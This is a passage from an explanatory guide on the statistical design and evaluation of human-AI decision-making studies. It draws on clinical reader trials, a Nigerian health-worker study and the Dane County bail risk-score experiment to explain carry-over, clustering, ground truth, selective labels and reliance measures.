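Without carry-over, the gains of 12 and 8 average to the true 10 points. With carry-over, the gains of 12 and 4 average to 8, so the study underestimates the model's benefit. Comparing the two groups' average scores over both sessions can reveal this. The average should be 76 whichever condition came first, but carry-over raises it to 78 for those who started with the model. A small study can easily miss this difference, because the check compares different people. A month between sessions may be long enough for operators to forget a scan, but not to lose a skill they learned. Assignment by operator is safer if the model is likely to teach operators something lasting.

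Some studies fix the order instead. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists read their 100 cases without the model, then read the same cases with it later that week. The unassisted reading always came first because the radiologists might otherwise have remembered the model's predictions. Practice effects don't cancel out in this design, because every assisted reading is also the radiologist's second reading of the case.

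A large chest X-ray experiment, reported by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, allows a rough comparison. According to *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), it used three designs:

- **Design 1:** 159 radiologists judged separate cases with and without AI.
- **Design 2:** 33 radiologists judged the same cases with and without AI in separate sessions.
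- **Design 3:** 35 radiologists judged 50 cases and then reviewed them again with AI.

The X-ray results that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed came from designs 2 and 3. The gain over the clinician alone was three to four times as large in design 3, where the radiologists got a second look along with the AI, as in design 2. The second look may explain part of the difference, but the two designs used different radiologists, and the difference could be due to chance.

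### Whether the advice comes first or second

An evaluator also has to choose when the advice appears. Operators may see it from the start, or only after recording their own answer, as in ChatBench's answer-first condition. In its guidance, the FDA links this choice to the product's intended use. If clinicians will read a scan alone before seeing the software's marks, the study can include both steps in one sitting. If the marks will be available throughout, the FDA suggests a crossover design, with separate sessions for reading with and without them.

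*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial whose main comparison was when physicians could use AI. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its analysis with theirs. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could use the AI from the outset. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. Graders who did not know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

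| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored significantly higher with AI than with conventional resources, by 9.9 points with AI first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points with AI second (4.0 to 9.6). The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (−1.7 to 7.6), and neither was the difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it. The trial therefore found augmentation but not synergy. The AI-alone score is less certain than the others because it comes from only 30 answers and the paper's abstract gives it as 90%.

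The order could still matter. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, and the confidence interval includes an advantage of 7 points for AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). But this was one of several secondary outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

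The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% is the AI-second group's score on the answers they gave before seeing the AI's advice. Collecting these answers removes differences between people and between cases from the comparison, because the same person supplies both scores on the same case. It also shows what the advice changed. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-second group's scores rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The same count isn't possible for the AI-first group, because there is no record of their unaided answers.

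But physicians who know that help is coming may put less effort into their unaided first answer, which makes the model look better. The FDA warns about this problem in reader studies and suggests ending some randomly chosen cases after the unaided reading, without telling readers which ones until they have answered. Low effort was probably not a large problem for Everett and colleagues, because physicians without AI had a median score of 74% on the same cases in the 2024 trial with 50 physicians.

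Writing down an answer before seeing advice may also make people think harder than they would at work, or make them more reluctant to change their minds. People who see advice first may instead lean towards it. Everett and colleagues cite evidence of this from *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 radiologists used one of two workflows that a company was considering deploying.

The first answer can influence the model too. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, although the model was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases from this group, the AI's initial list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In the AI-first group, where the AI hadn't seen the physician's answer, its list did so only 3% of the time. A model that repeats the physician's ideas is less useful as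 a second opinion. Evaluators who want the unaided answer only for their records can collect it on a separate form that the model never receives.

### When several readers judge the same cases

In a reader study, ten radiologists might each read 200 scans with and without a model. This produces 2,000 pairs of readings, but they are not 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. Let *d<sub>jk</sub>* be the score of reader *j* on case *k* with the model, minus the same reader's score on that case without it. Then

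$$d_{jk} = \Delta + a_j + b_k + e_{jk}$$

Here *Δ* is the average gain from the model, *a<sub>j</sub>* is how far reader *j*'s gain is above or below that average, and *b<sub>k</sub>* is how far the gain on case *k* is above or below it. The remainder, *e<sub>jk</sub>*, combines chance variation with the interaction between reader and case, for example when a model's mark helps one radiologist with a scan but confuses her colleague. General skill does not appear because it affects both readings and cancels out.

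With *J* readers and *K* cases, the variance of the estimated average gain is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{JK}$$

An analysis that treats all readings as independent divides all three terms by *JK*, as though every pair of readings came from a new reader and a new case. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for readers, 0.2 for cases and 0.455 for the remainder, the correct standard error for ten readers and 200 cases is 2.4 percentage points, but the naive analysis gives 1.1. For a measured gain of 3.5 points, the naive 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 5.7 and appears to show a clear benefit, but the correct interval runs from −1.1 to 8.1, so there may be no benefit.

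Even with unlimited cases, a study with ten readers would still have a standard error of 0.05/√10, or 1.6 points, because a different ten radiologists might gain more or less from the model.

Many reader studies use a score that exists only for a whole set of cases. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen positive case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen negative one. The usual analysis, named after the statisticians Obuchowski and Rockette, therefore starts from each reader's AUC in each condition. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives the model as

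$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where *θ̂<sub>ij</sub>* is the AUC of reader *j* in condition *i* (with or without AI), *μ* is a constant and *τ<sub>i</sub>* is the effect of the condition. *R<sub>j</sub>* is the reader's general skill, and (*τR*)<sub>*ij*</sub> is how differently that reader responds to the condition. The errors *ε<sub>ij</sub>* correlate with one another because everyone reads the same cases. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy scans, all the readers' scores rise together.

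The FDA recommends confidence intervals that account for variation in both readers and cases. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* is a recent AI study that does this. An analysis that ignores variation between readers can support conclusions only about the readers who took part, which is of little use to a hospital with different readers.

*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* mentions split-plot designs, in which each group of readers reads a different portion of the cases, as an alternative to having every reader read every case. According to the FDA, however, statistical power for a given number of cases is greatest when everyone reads all of them.

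### When each clinician sees many patients

In live care, a single clinician usually decides each case. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, partly because the clinician treats them the same way. The *within-clinician correlation*, *ρ*, measures this similarity. It is 0 if knowing one patient's outcome doesn't help predict the others', and 1 if all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome.

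If an evaluator assigns assistance by clinician and each clinician sees *m* patients, the variance of the result grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the *effective sample*, the number of unrelated patients who would provide as much information. Agweyu and colleagues analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians, or about 91 each. If the correlation is 0.01, then

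$$1 + (90.7-1)\times 0.01 \approx 1.9, \qquad \frac{9{,}347}{1.9} \approx 4{,}900$$

Even a correlation of 0.01 thus reduces the effective sample by almost half and makes the confidence interval about 38% wider. That value is an assumption. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. At 0.05, the effective sample would be only about 1,700. Evaluators should therefore estimate the correlation from past records before they set the sample size. They also need a margin for uneven workloads, which increase the design effect.

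Recruiting more clinicians increases the effective sample more than following more patients per clinician. With a correlation of 0.01, doubling the number of patients per clinician would raise it from 4,900 to about 6,700, while doubling the number of clinicians would raise it to about 9,900.

Assigning assistance by site reduces the effective sample even further. The patients came from 16 clinics, about 584 per clinic. If the correlation within clinics were also 0.01, the design effect would be 6.8 and the effective sample about 1,400. Assigning by patient would largely avoid this loss, because each clinician's habits would affect both groups.

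The same correction applies to studies with archived cases. In the earlier example, detecting a gain of 3 points over the AI alone required about 2,380 independent tasks. If each operator decides 50 tasks, and gains on tasks decided by the same operator have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.49, so the study needs about 3,550 tasks and 71 operators.

### What a report must contain

Two sets of guidelines cover most of what a reader needs to judge a study in medicine. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which is for small, early studies in live care and has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* describes CONSORT-AI, which is for randomised trials and adds 14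 items on AI to CONSORT, the general standard for reporting trials. The table combines their main requirements with what a closed-loop evaluation also needs, such as the result for the AI alone.

| | What to report | What readers cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | When and where the researchers registered the study, its main outcome and its analysis | Whether they chose the outcome after seeing the results |
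| Model version | The exact model, its instructions and settings, and any change during the study | Whether the result applies to the model they might use |
| Interface | What the model receives, and what the operator sees and when | Whether a different screen might change the result |
| Training | What operators learned about the tool and how much they practised | Whether they were still learning during the test |
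| Actual use | How often operators opened the advice and how often they followed it | Whether they rejected the advice or never saw it |
| All arms | Results for the human alone, the AI alone and the team, including any that show no benefit | Whether the team is the best option |
| Deviations | Dropouts, software faults and departures from the protocol in each group | Whether the groups remained comparable |

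The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) replaced the 2010 version of the general standard for reporting trials, but CONSORT-AI's items refer to the 2010 version. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* replaced the earlier general standard for trial protocols, the plans that researchers write beforehand. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, lists the 2022 text as the reference for DECIDE-AI. The newer *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) covers medical studies of language models more broadly. Researchers who run a trial of a chatbot therefore have to combine several documents.

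Most reports fall short of these standards. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 trial reports against CONSORT-AI. Only 23% fully met the item on the model version, and 34% fully met the item on how people handled the model's input. Ko and colleagues counted an item as fully met only if the report answered every question under it. The version item, for instance, also covers whether the version changed during the trial. When they gave credit for partial answers, the score for handling input rose from 34% to 69%.

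Following CONSORT-AI more closely would still leave gaps in reporting, because its items suit inputs such as scans, whose quality researchers can check in advance. None of the 72 reports to which the item on poor or missing input applied fully explained how the researchers handled it. In a chatbot trial, participants write the input during the study, so readers would learn more from a published set of conversations than from a quality threshold. CONSORT-AI also has no item for the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model, and only 27% of the reports included it.

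*From Tool to Teammate* shows why actual use and deviations from the protocol matter. A third of the AI-second group never wrote to the AI beyond the required input, compared with 11% of the AI-first group. In 10% of the AI-second cases, the AI failed to display the joint analysis central to the design. Six physicians, all in the AI-second group, departed from the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers.

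Everett and colleagues kept these six in the main analysis, where AI-first physicians were 57 seconds faster per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. The main analysis is more trustworthy because removing people from only one group undoes the random assignment. Readers could not have noticed this problem if the report had given only the 92-second difference and left out the six physicians.

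## Deciding what counts as a good decision

An evaluator needs a ground truth to score decisions, but for many decisions nobody knows the right answer for certain. A biopsy can confirm a radiologist's reading of a scan, but no test shows whether a family doctor chose the best of three reasonable treatments. Evaluators therefore rely on imperfect substitutes, and which substitute they choose can determine whether the model appears to help.

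### Candidates for the ground truth

| Ground truth | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the written record | Whether the decision fits the recorded facts | Facts that the operator overlooked or left out |
| An independent expert decides the same case | How the decision compares with that of someone who saw the same person | The expert's own mistakes, and how much each difference matters |
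| Objective tests | Whether the person had a particular condition | Conditions that have no test |
| Later outcomes | What happened to the person | Small effects, and what a different decision would have led to |

Rating written records is usually the cheapest option, because experts can do it at any time and without the patient. But *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a review focuses on whether the record is internally consistent. Suppose a patient has lost weight, but the health worker doesn't ask about it and diagnoses indigestion. The diagnosis fits every symptom in the notes, so a reviewer may approve it. A second clinician who examines the patient might discover the weight loss, but this requires another consultation, and the second clinician can also be wrong.

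Later outcomes matter most to patients but are hard to use. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues note in their 2025 presentation *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* that better care almost always has small effects on health, so only a large study can detect them. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, for example, experts rated assisted clinicians' notes more highly, but the rate of treatment failure did not clearly change.

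### Two clinics in Nigeria

Abaluck and colleagues applied several of these standards to the same decisions, at two private clinics in the city of Kano. The operators were 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and often provide care where there are no doctors. Each visit had five steps:

1. The health worker saw the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment.
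2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician examined the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient. Neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them. Only adults could have the anaemia test, and only women and girls aged seven or over the urine test.
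5. The physician reviewed all the results and rated the health worker's two plans, without being told which one the model had influenced.

The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. The physicians were supposed to read the two plans in random order, but because of a software error they always saw the unassisted plan first until late February. Physicians tended to judge the first plan more harshly, so this order would have made the model look better. Abaluck and colleagues therefore analysed ratings only from the 491 later visits, 450 of which had been rated.

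The feedback led health workers to change the prescriptions in 54% of the plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. They said the feedback had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients.

The table shows how the plans scored on four measures. The last column gives the change in percentage points after the model's feedback, with standard errors in brackets.

| Yardstick | What it counts | Unassisted plans | Change |
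|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by the on-site physician (450 patients) | Plans with any treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 (1.6) |
| | Plans that would cause short-term harm | 52.4% | −1.8 (1.7) |
| Agreement with the physician's own plan (660 patients) | Plans missing a drug that the physician prescribed | 65.6% | −1.4 (0.8) |
| | Plans missing a diagnosis that the physician made | 73.0% | −0.2 (0.7) |
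| Laboratory tests (354 to 575 patients) | Malaria tests for patients without malaria | 52.2% | −3.8 (1.3) |
| | Urine tests for patients without an infection | 7.1% | +3.7 (1.2) |
| | Anaemia tests for patients without anaemia | 8.2% | +5.1 (1.2) |
| Ratings by academic physicians (59 patients) | Plans with any treatment error | 63.4% | −15.8 (4.4) |

The on-site physicians saw little or no improvement. The 95% confidence interval for treatment errors runs from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 2.2, so a large benefit is unlikely. The physicians found slightly fewer plans with missing drugs or care instructions, but also more tests they considered useless. The health workers' plans hardly became more like the physicians' own.

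The laboratory results were mixed. After the model's feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for people who didn't have malaria, but more urine and anaemia tests for people who didn't have those conditions. A negative test isn't necessarily a mistake, because a careful clinician sometimes tests to rule out a disease. But the extra tests found almost nobody who was ill. Of the 49 patients with anaemia, health workers ordered the test for four before the feedback and five after it, while the number of negative anaemia tests rose from 37 to 60. The feedback also didn't clearly improve whether patients with and without the three conditions would have received the right treatment.

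The physicians ordered the anaemia test for only four of the 49 patients. If plans had been judged only by agreement with the physician, most of those that missed anaemia would have counted as correct, because the physician had missed it too.

### Why the yardsticks disagreed

Only the academic physicians, who worked at a university and a teaching hospital in Kano, reported a large improvement, of 15.8 points. They reviewed 59 patients for whom the on-site physicians had either rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or rated the two plans very differently. Because this sample was unusual, the improvement does not apply to the average patient.

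However, the selection doesn't explain the disagreement, because the on-site physicians rated the same 59 patients. The academics judged the assisted plan less harmful for 38% of patients and the unassisted plan less harmful for 13%. For the on-site physicians, the figures were 34% and 41%. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because there were so few patients. The two groups also gave similar estimates of how much the model reduced long-term harm.

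Abaluck and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In one example, a health worker had prescribed the painkiller naproxen for a patient with a painful leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model's feedback was to recheck the pressure and, if it was still high, treat it before giving the painkiller. Someone reading the notes can see that the first plan did not address a dangerous reading.

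The academics may have valued such advice more because they had more training and knew more about the long-term risks. But the on-site physicians had met the patients, and may have thought that treating the blood pressure wouldn't solve the immediate problem or wouldn't work. The clinics' priorities may also have influenced them. The model was instructed to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease. If one group judged the patient's long-term health and the other judged the complaint that brought the patient in, their ratings could differ even if neither made a mistake. Evaluators should therefore tell raters which one to judge.

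Raters also disagreed about individual plans. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Kappa between the on-site physician and the two academics was 0.03 and 0.06 for short-term harm, and about 0.3 for long-term harm. A study with one rater per case would not have revealed this disagreement.

Abaluck and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in their preregistered plan that the on-site physicians might make medical errors too. The academics checked the physicians' work for the 59 patients and reported serious errors in only two cases. This is reassuring, but the academics relied on the physicians' own notes, so they could not have noticed a symptom that the physician had missed.

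Knowing which plan was assisted could also have influenced the ratings. When the on-site physicians guessed, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to prefer the plan they believed was assisted. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the estimated effect of the model.

### Which recommendations the health workers followed

The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes to the plan per patient. Abaluck and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, classify whether each change would bring the plan closer to the physician's. It classified 53% as closer, 35% as further away and 12% as unclear.

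Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They followed 37% of those that would bring the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would take it further away, so they hardly filtered out the unhelpful ones. They were more selective about general advice, such as instructions for care at home, following 34% of the helpful recommendations and 11% of the unhelpful ones. For laboratory tests, they followed 48% of the helpful recommendations and 45% of the unhelpful ones, and more than half of the model's recommendations on tests would have taken the plan further from the physician's.

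These figures depend on GPT-5's classifications and on the assumption that the physician's plan is correct. The anaemia results show that this assumption can be wrong, because a recommendation to test an anaemic patient would count as unhelpful if the physician had not ordered the test.

The health workers' notes might also have left out facts that the model needed. To check this, Abaluck and colleagues reran the model with the physicians' descriptions of symptoms and examinations in place of the health workers'. Its recommendations on tests came closer to the physicians' decisions, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that departed from the physician's plan, so better notes would have solved only part of the problem.

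The study took place outside the malaria season, when only 2.6% of those screened had the disease, and its health workers were better trained than most. They also knew that nobody would carry out their plans. In ordinary work, patients who demand antibiotics or clinics that profit from selling drugs might cause more overtreatment, which would give the model more errors to correct. The health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, so many cases were harder than those they usually treat alone.

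### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, but missing an infection is usually worse than treating a healthy patient. An evaluator can give the two errors different weights:

$$L = p_{\text{missed}} + \ell\, p_{\text{needless}}$$

Here *p*<sub>missed</sub> is the share of cases in which the operator should have acted but didn't, and *p*<sub>needless</sub> is the share in which the operator acted without need. The weight *ℓ* is how bad a needless action is relative to a missed one. If *ℓ* is 1, the loss *L* is the ordinary error rate.

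Suppose that out of 100 patients, clinicians alone miss 4 infections and treat 10 uninfected patients. With a model, they miss 2 infections and treat 18 uninfected patients. The model increases the number of errors from 14 to 20. But if a needless treatment is a fifth as bad as a missed infection, the loss falls from 4 + (10 × 0.2) = 6 to 2 + (18 × 0.2) = 5.6. The model prevents two missed infections but adds eight needless treatments, so it is worth using only if a needless treatment is less than a quarter as bad as a missed infection (*ℓ* < 0.25).

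The right value of *ℓ* depends on how people weigh the two harms, so it can't be determined by statistics alone. An evaluator can still report the value at which the conclusion changes, as in this example, and let those responsible for the decision choose *ℓ*.

Real errors come in more than two sizes. Abaluck and colleagues asked raters to estimate how much healthy life a patient would lose if the health worker's plan replaced the physician's. Six days of unpleasant symptoms that reduce quality of life by a third, for example, count as two healthy days lost. To help raters judge, the researchers provided benchmark errors, including these:

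| Error | Healthy life lost |
|---|---|
| Giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic | 5 hours |
| Not prescribing long-term medication for gout | 8 days |
| Not treating a child's uncomplicated malaria | 11 weeks |
| Not giving a child with septic shock the right antibiotics | 28 years |

The researchers calculated the benchmarks from medical studies, but the one for septic shock appears to contain a mistake. They took a 12.2% risk of death within two days and assumed that the wrong antibiotics make death about five times as likely, which adds about 49 percentage points. A five-year-old in Nigeria can expect about 57 more healthy years, so they calculated a loss of about 28 healthy years. But the 2009 study they cite, by Kumar and colleagues, found a fivefold reduction in survival, not a fivefold rise in deaths. Survival would then fall by 70 points, from 87.8% to about 17.6%, and the loss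 would be about 40 healthy years.

On such a scale, a few cases can dominate the result, since one child with septic shock outweighs tens of thousands of unnecessary antibiotics. The average unassisted plan would have led to a loss of 1,018 hours of healthy life. The model reduced this loss by an estimated 147 hours, with a standard error of 353, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. Abaluck and colleagues had expected a few extreme cases to make the average imprecise, so they chose simpler main outcomes, such as which of the two plans would lead to a smaller loss of healthy life.

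### Selective labels

Sometimes a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can see whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because a label, the record of what happened, exists only for some decisions.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as widespread well beyond criminal justice, especially where decisions screen people in or out. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

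*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on cases with known outcomes learns about the kind of people for whom a human had already made a particular prediction. In the bail example, it learns how often people reoffend among those a judge considered safe enough to release, rather than among all defendants.

Predicting the missing outcomes from similar people who were released is also risky, because judges use information that isn't in the data. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives the example of a defendant's demeanour. If defendants who seem responsible are more likely both to be released and to return to court, detained defendants would have returned less often than released defendants with the same criminal record. For some defendants, there may be no similar released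 person to learn from. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

The Nigerian study offered patients tests for three conditions whether or not anyone had ordered them, which largely avoided selective labels for those conditions. A court cannot similarly release every defendant to observe the outcomes.

### Comparing errors without counting them

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can show whether AI recommendations reduce a judge's errors, even though some of those errors cannot be observed. The method requires choosing at random the cases in which the judge sees the AI's recommendation.

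In this example with invented counts, a court has 2,000 defendants, and its judge sees a recommendation for a random half of them. The judge makes an error by releasing someone who then commits a crime or by detaining someone who would not have committed one. Let *f* be the unknown number of people the judge needlessly detained in the half without recommendations.

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
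|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a crime (an error) | 160 | 130 |
| Released, committed no crime | 640 | 630 |
| Detained, would have committed no crime (an error) | *f* | *f* + 10 |
| Detained, would have committed a crime | 200 − *f* | 230 − *f* |
| **Total errors** | **160 + *f*** | **140 + *f*** |

The court's records contain the first two rows and the total number of detained people, which is 200 without recommendations and 240 with them. They don't show how the detained people divide between the third and fourth rows.

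Because cases were assigned at random, both groups contain the same number of people who would commit no crime if released, apart from chance differences. Without recommendations, the judge released 640 of these people and detained *f*. With recommendations, the judge released 630, and so must have detained *f* + 10. The recommendations therefore prevented 30 wrongful releases and added 10 needless detentions, a net reduction of 20 errors per 1,000 cases.

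The total number of errors remains unknown, but it falls by 20 whether *f* is 50 (from 210 to 190) or 150 (from 310 to 290).

The method also works when one error is worse than the other. If a needless detention is *ℓ* times as bad as a wrongful release, the recommendations change the loss by −30 + 10*ℓ* per 1,000 cases, so they help if *ℓ* is below 3 and do harm if it is above 3.

Besides random assignment, the method assumes that a recommendation can affect the outcome only by changing the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if the judge told defendants their risk scores and knowing them changed how the defendants behaved. The method also assumes that recommendations in earlier cases don't affect how the judge decides later ones.

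### Why the AI alone yields only bounds

The AI never makes the decision in the experiment, but the evaluator can calculate its recommendation in every case. If the AI recommends detaining someone whom the judge released, the court's records show how that person behaved, so the evaluator knows which was right. If the AI recommends releasing someone whom the judge detained, the evaluator can't know which was right, because the records can't show how that person would have behaved if released.

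Suppose the AI would have released 50 of the 200 people whom the invented judge detained when given no recommendations. If all 50 would have committed crimes, the AI made 50 errors that the judge avoided. If none would have, the judge made 50 errors that the AI avoided. The experiment can therefore only put bounds on the AI's total errors minus the judge's, and those bounds are 100 apart. They are closer together when the judge and the AI agree more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues bring them closer still by combining information from the cases with and without recommendations.

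### The court experiment in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes what its authors believe was the first randomised field trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and tested the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information to recommend either cash bail or a *signature bond*, which releases the person on a signed promise to appear in court.

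Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the printout to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and nobody else knew them in advance, so prosecutors could not influence which cases came with a printout. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

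The table shows the results for new crimes in 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first case.

| | Without recommendations (943 cases) | With recommendations (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The reasoning from the invented example applies here too. Signature bonds followed by a crime fell by 1.1 percentage points. Signature bonds without a crime rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail must have fallen by the same amount. In the raw counts, the two kinds of error together fell by about 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the cases and also found no significant change. The experiment gives no good evidence that the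 recommendations helped, but the raw counts don't rule out a useful improvement.

The judge paid some attention to the recommendations. The judge's decisions matched them in about 70% of cases when the judge could not see them and 76% when the judge could.

The experiment supports three comparisons:

| Comparison | What the method provides | Result for new crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with recommendations and judge alone | An estimate of the difference in errors | No significant difference |
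| Recommendations alone and judge alone | Bounds only | Recommendations alone would impose more needless cash bail |
| Recommendations alone and judge with recommendations | Bounds only | Similar to the comparison with the judge alone |

Bounds can still be informative, as counts in slides by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) show. In 943 cases, the judge saw no recommendation from the tool. The judge gave a signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail in 195 of them, and imposed cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond in 89. Even if the judge was wrong to impose bail in all 89, the tool would have imposed more needless bail if at least 90 of the 195 people committed no new crime. That is 46% of the 195, compared with the 70% of all people given signature bonds by the unassisted judge who committed no new crime.

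Whether the judge alone is better overall depends on how bad needless bail is considered to be. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone had the lower loss when one needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a crime. At lower ratios, including equal weights, the result was ambiguous. No ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100, clearly favoured the tool.

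They also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide each case from the facts the tool uses. It too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. Current models are much stronger, but they would have the same disadvantage if they received only those facts, without the police account or the defence's information.

The results come from one county and use interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. The analysis also assumes that earlier cases don't affect later decisions. This may not hold, because the same judge decided cases with and without the printout, and carry-over between them could hide part of the effect. Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

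The definition of an error is also incomplete, because it considers only what a person would do after receiving a signature bond. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime after a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented it. Of the 238 people who received cash bail without recommendations, 53 still committed a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but explain that considering what a person would do under both decisions generally requires stronger assumptions.

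## Measuring how operators use right and wrong advice

Two teams can be equally accurate even though operators in one reject too much correct advice and operators in the other accept too much incorrect advice. These problems have different remedies, so evaluators need to measure how operators respond to correct and incorrect advice separately, as well as the team's accuracy.

### What the common measures count

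*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice and found little agreement on how to measure it. The table shows the most common measures for the earlier example, in which the AI alone is right in 90% of cases, the operator alone in 80% and the team in 88.6%. Out of 100 cases, the operator disagrees with the AI in 26. He adopts its advice in 12.6 of the 18 where it is right and in 4 of the 8 where it is wrong.

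| Measure | What it counts | Data needed besides the AI's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the AI's output | Final decision | 90.6% |
| Switching | Cases in which the operator changes his answer after seeing the advice | First answer, final decision | 16.6% |
| Accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) | Wrong outputs that the final decision matches | Final decision, ground truth | 60% |
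| Rejecting right advice (under-reliance) | Right outputs that the final decision departs from | Final decision, ground truth | 6% |
| Relative AI reliance | Right advice adopted after a wrong first answer | First answer, final decision, ground truth | 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | Wrong advice rejected after a right first answer | First answer, final decision, ground truth | 50% |

Agreement and switching measure how closely operators follow the AI, but not whether they are right to follow it. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because in 74 of these 100 cases the operator had reached the AI's answer by himself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that such cases reveal nothing about reliance, since the operator may have ignored the advice.

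The same cases distort the next two measures. The AI is wrong in 10 cases, but in 2 of them the operator had already made the same mistake. He accepts 6 of the 10 wrong outputs, but the AI misled him in only 4 of the 8 cases where it could have. He rejects 5.4 of the 90 right outputs, or 6%, but these are 30% of the 18 that could have corrected him. Rates of 60% and 6% suggest that he accepts nearly all advice, while rates of 50% and 30% suggest that he often doubts the AI, but in the wrong cases. Evaluators should therefore state which cases they counted.

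The last two measures avoid this problem because they count only cases where the advice disagrees with the operator's first answer, but they require operators to answer before seeing the advice. People did this in 20 of the 22 experiments, and answering first can itself change how they respond to the advice. If operators see the advice from the start, an evaluator can compare them with an unaided group, as in the Madrid consultations. That comparison shows how often the advice misleads operators on average, but not which decisions it changed.

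### Why stated trust is no substitute

Most of the experiments also asked people to rate their confidence, their trust in the AI or its usefulness. Ratings are easy to collect and need no ground truth, but they measure attitudes rather than behavior. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, notes that people may report little trust and still follow advice under time pressure, or report high trust and ignore it in critical cases. In the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people put more trust in the explanations that helped them catch fewer errors.

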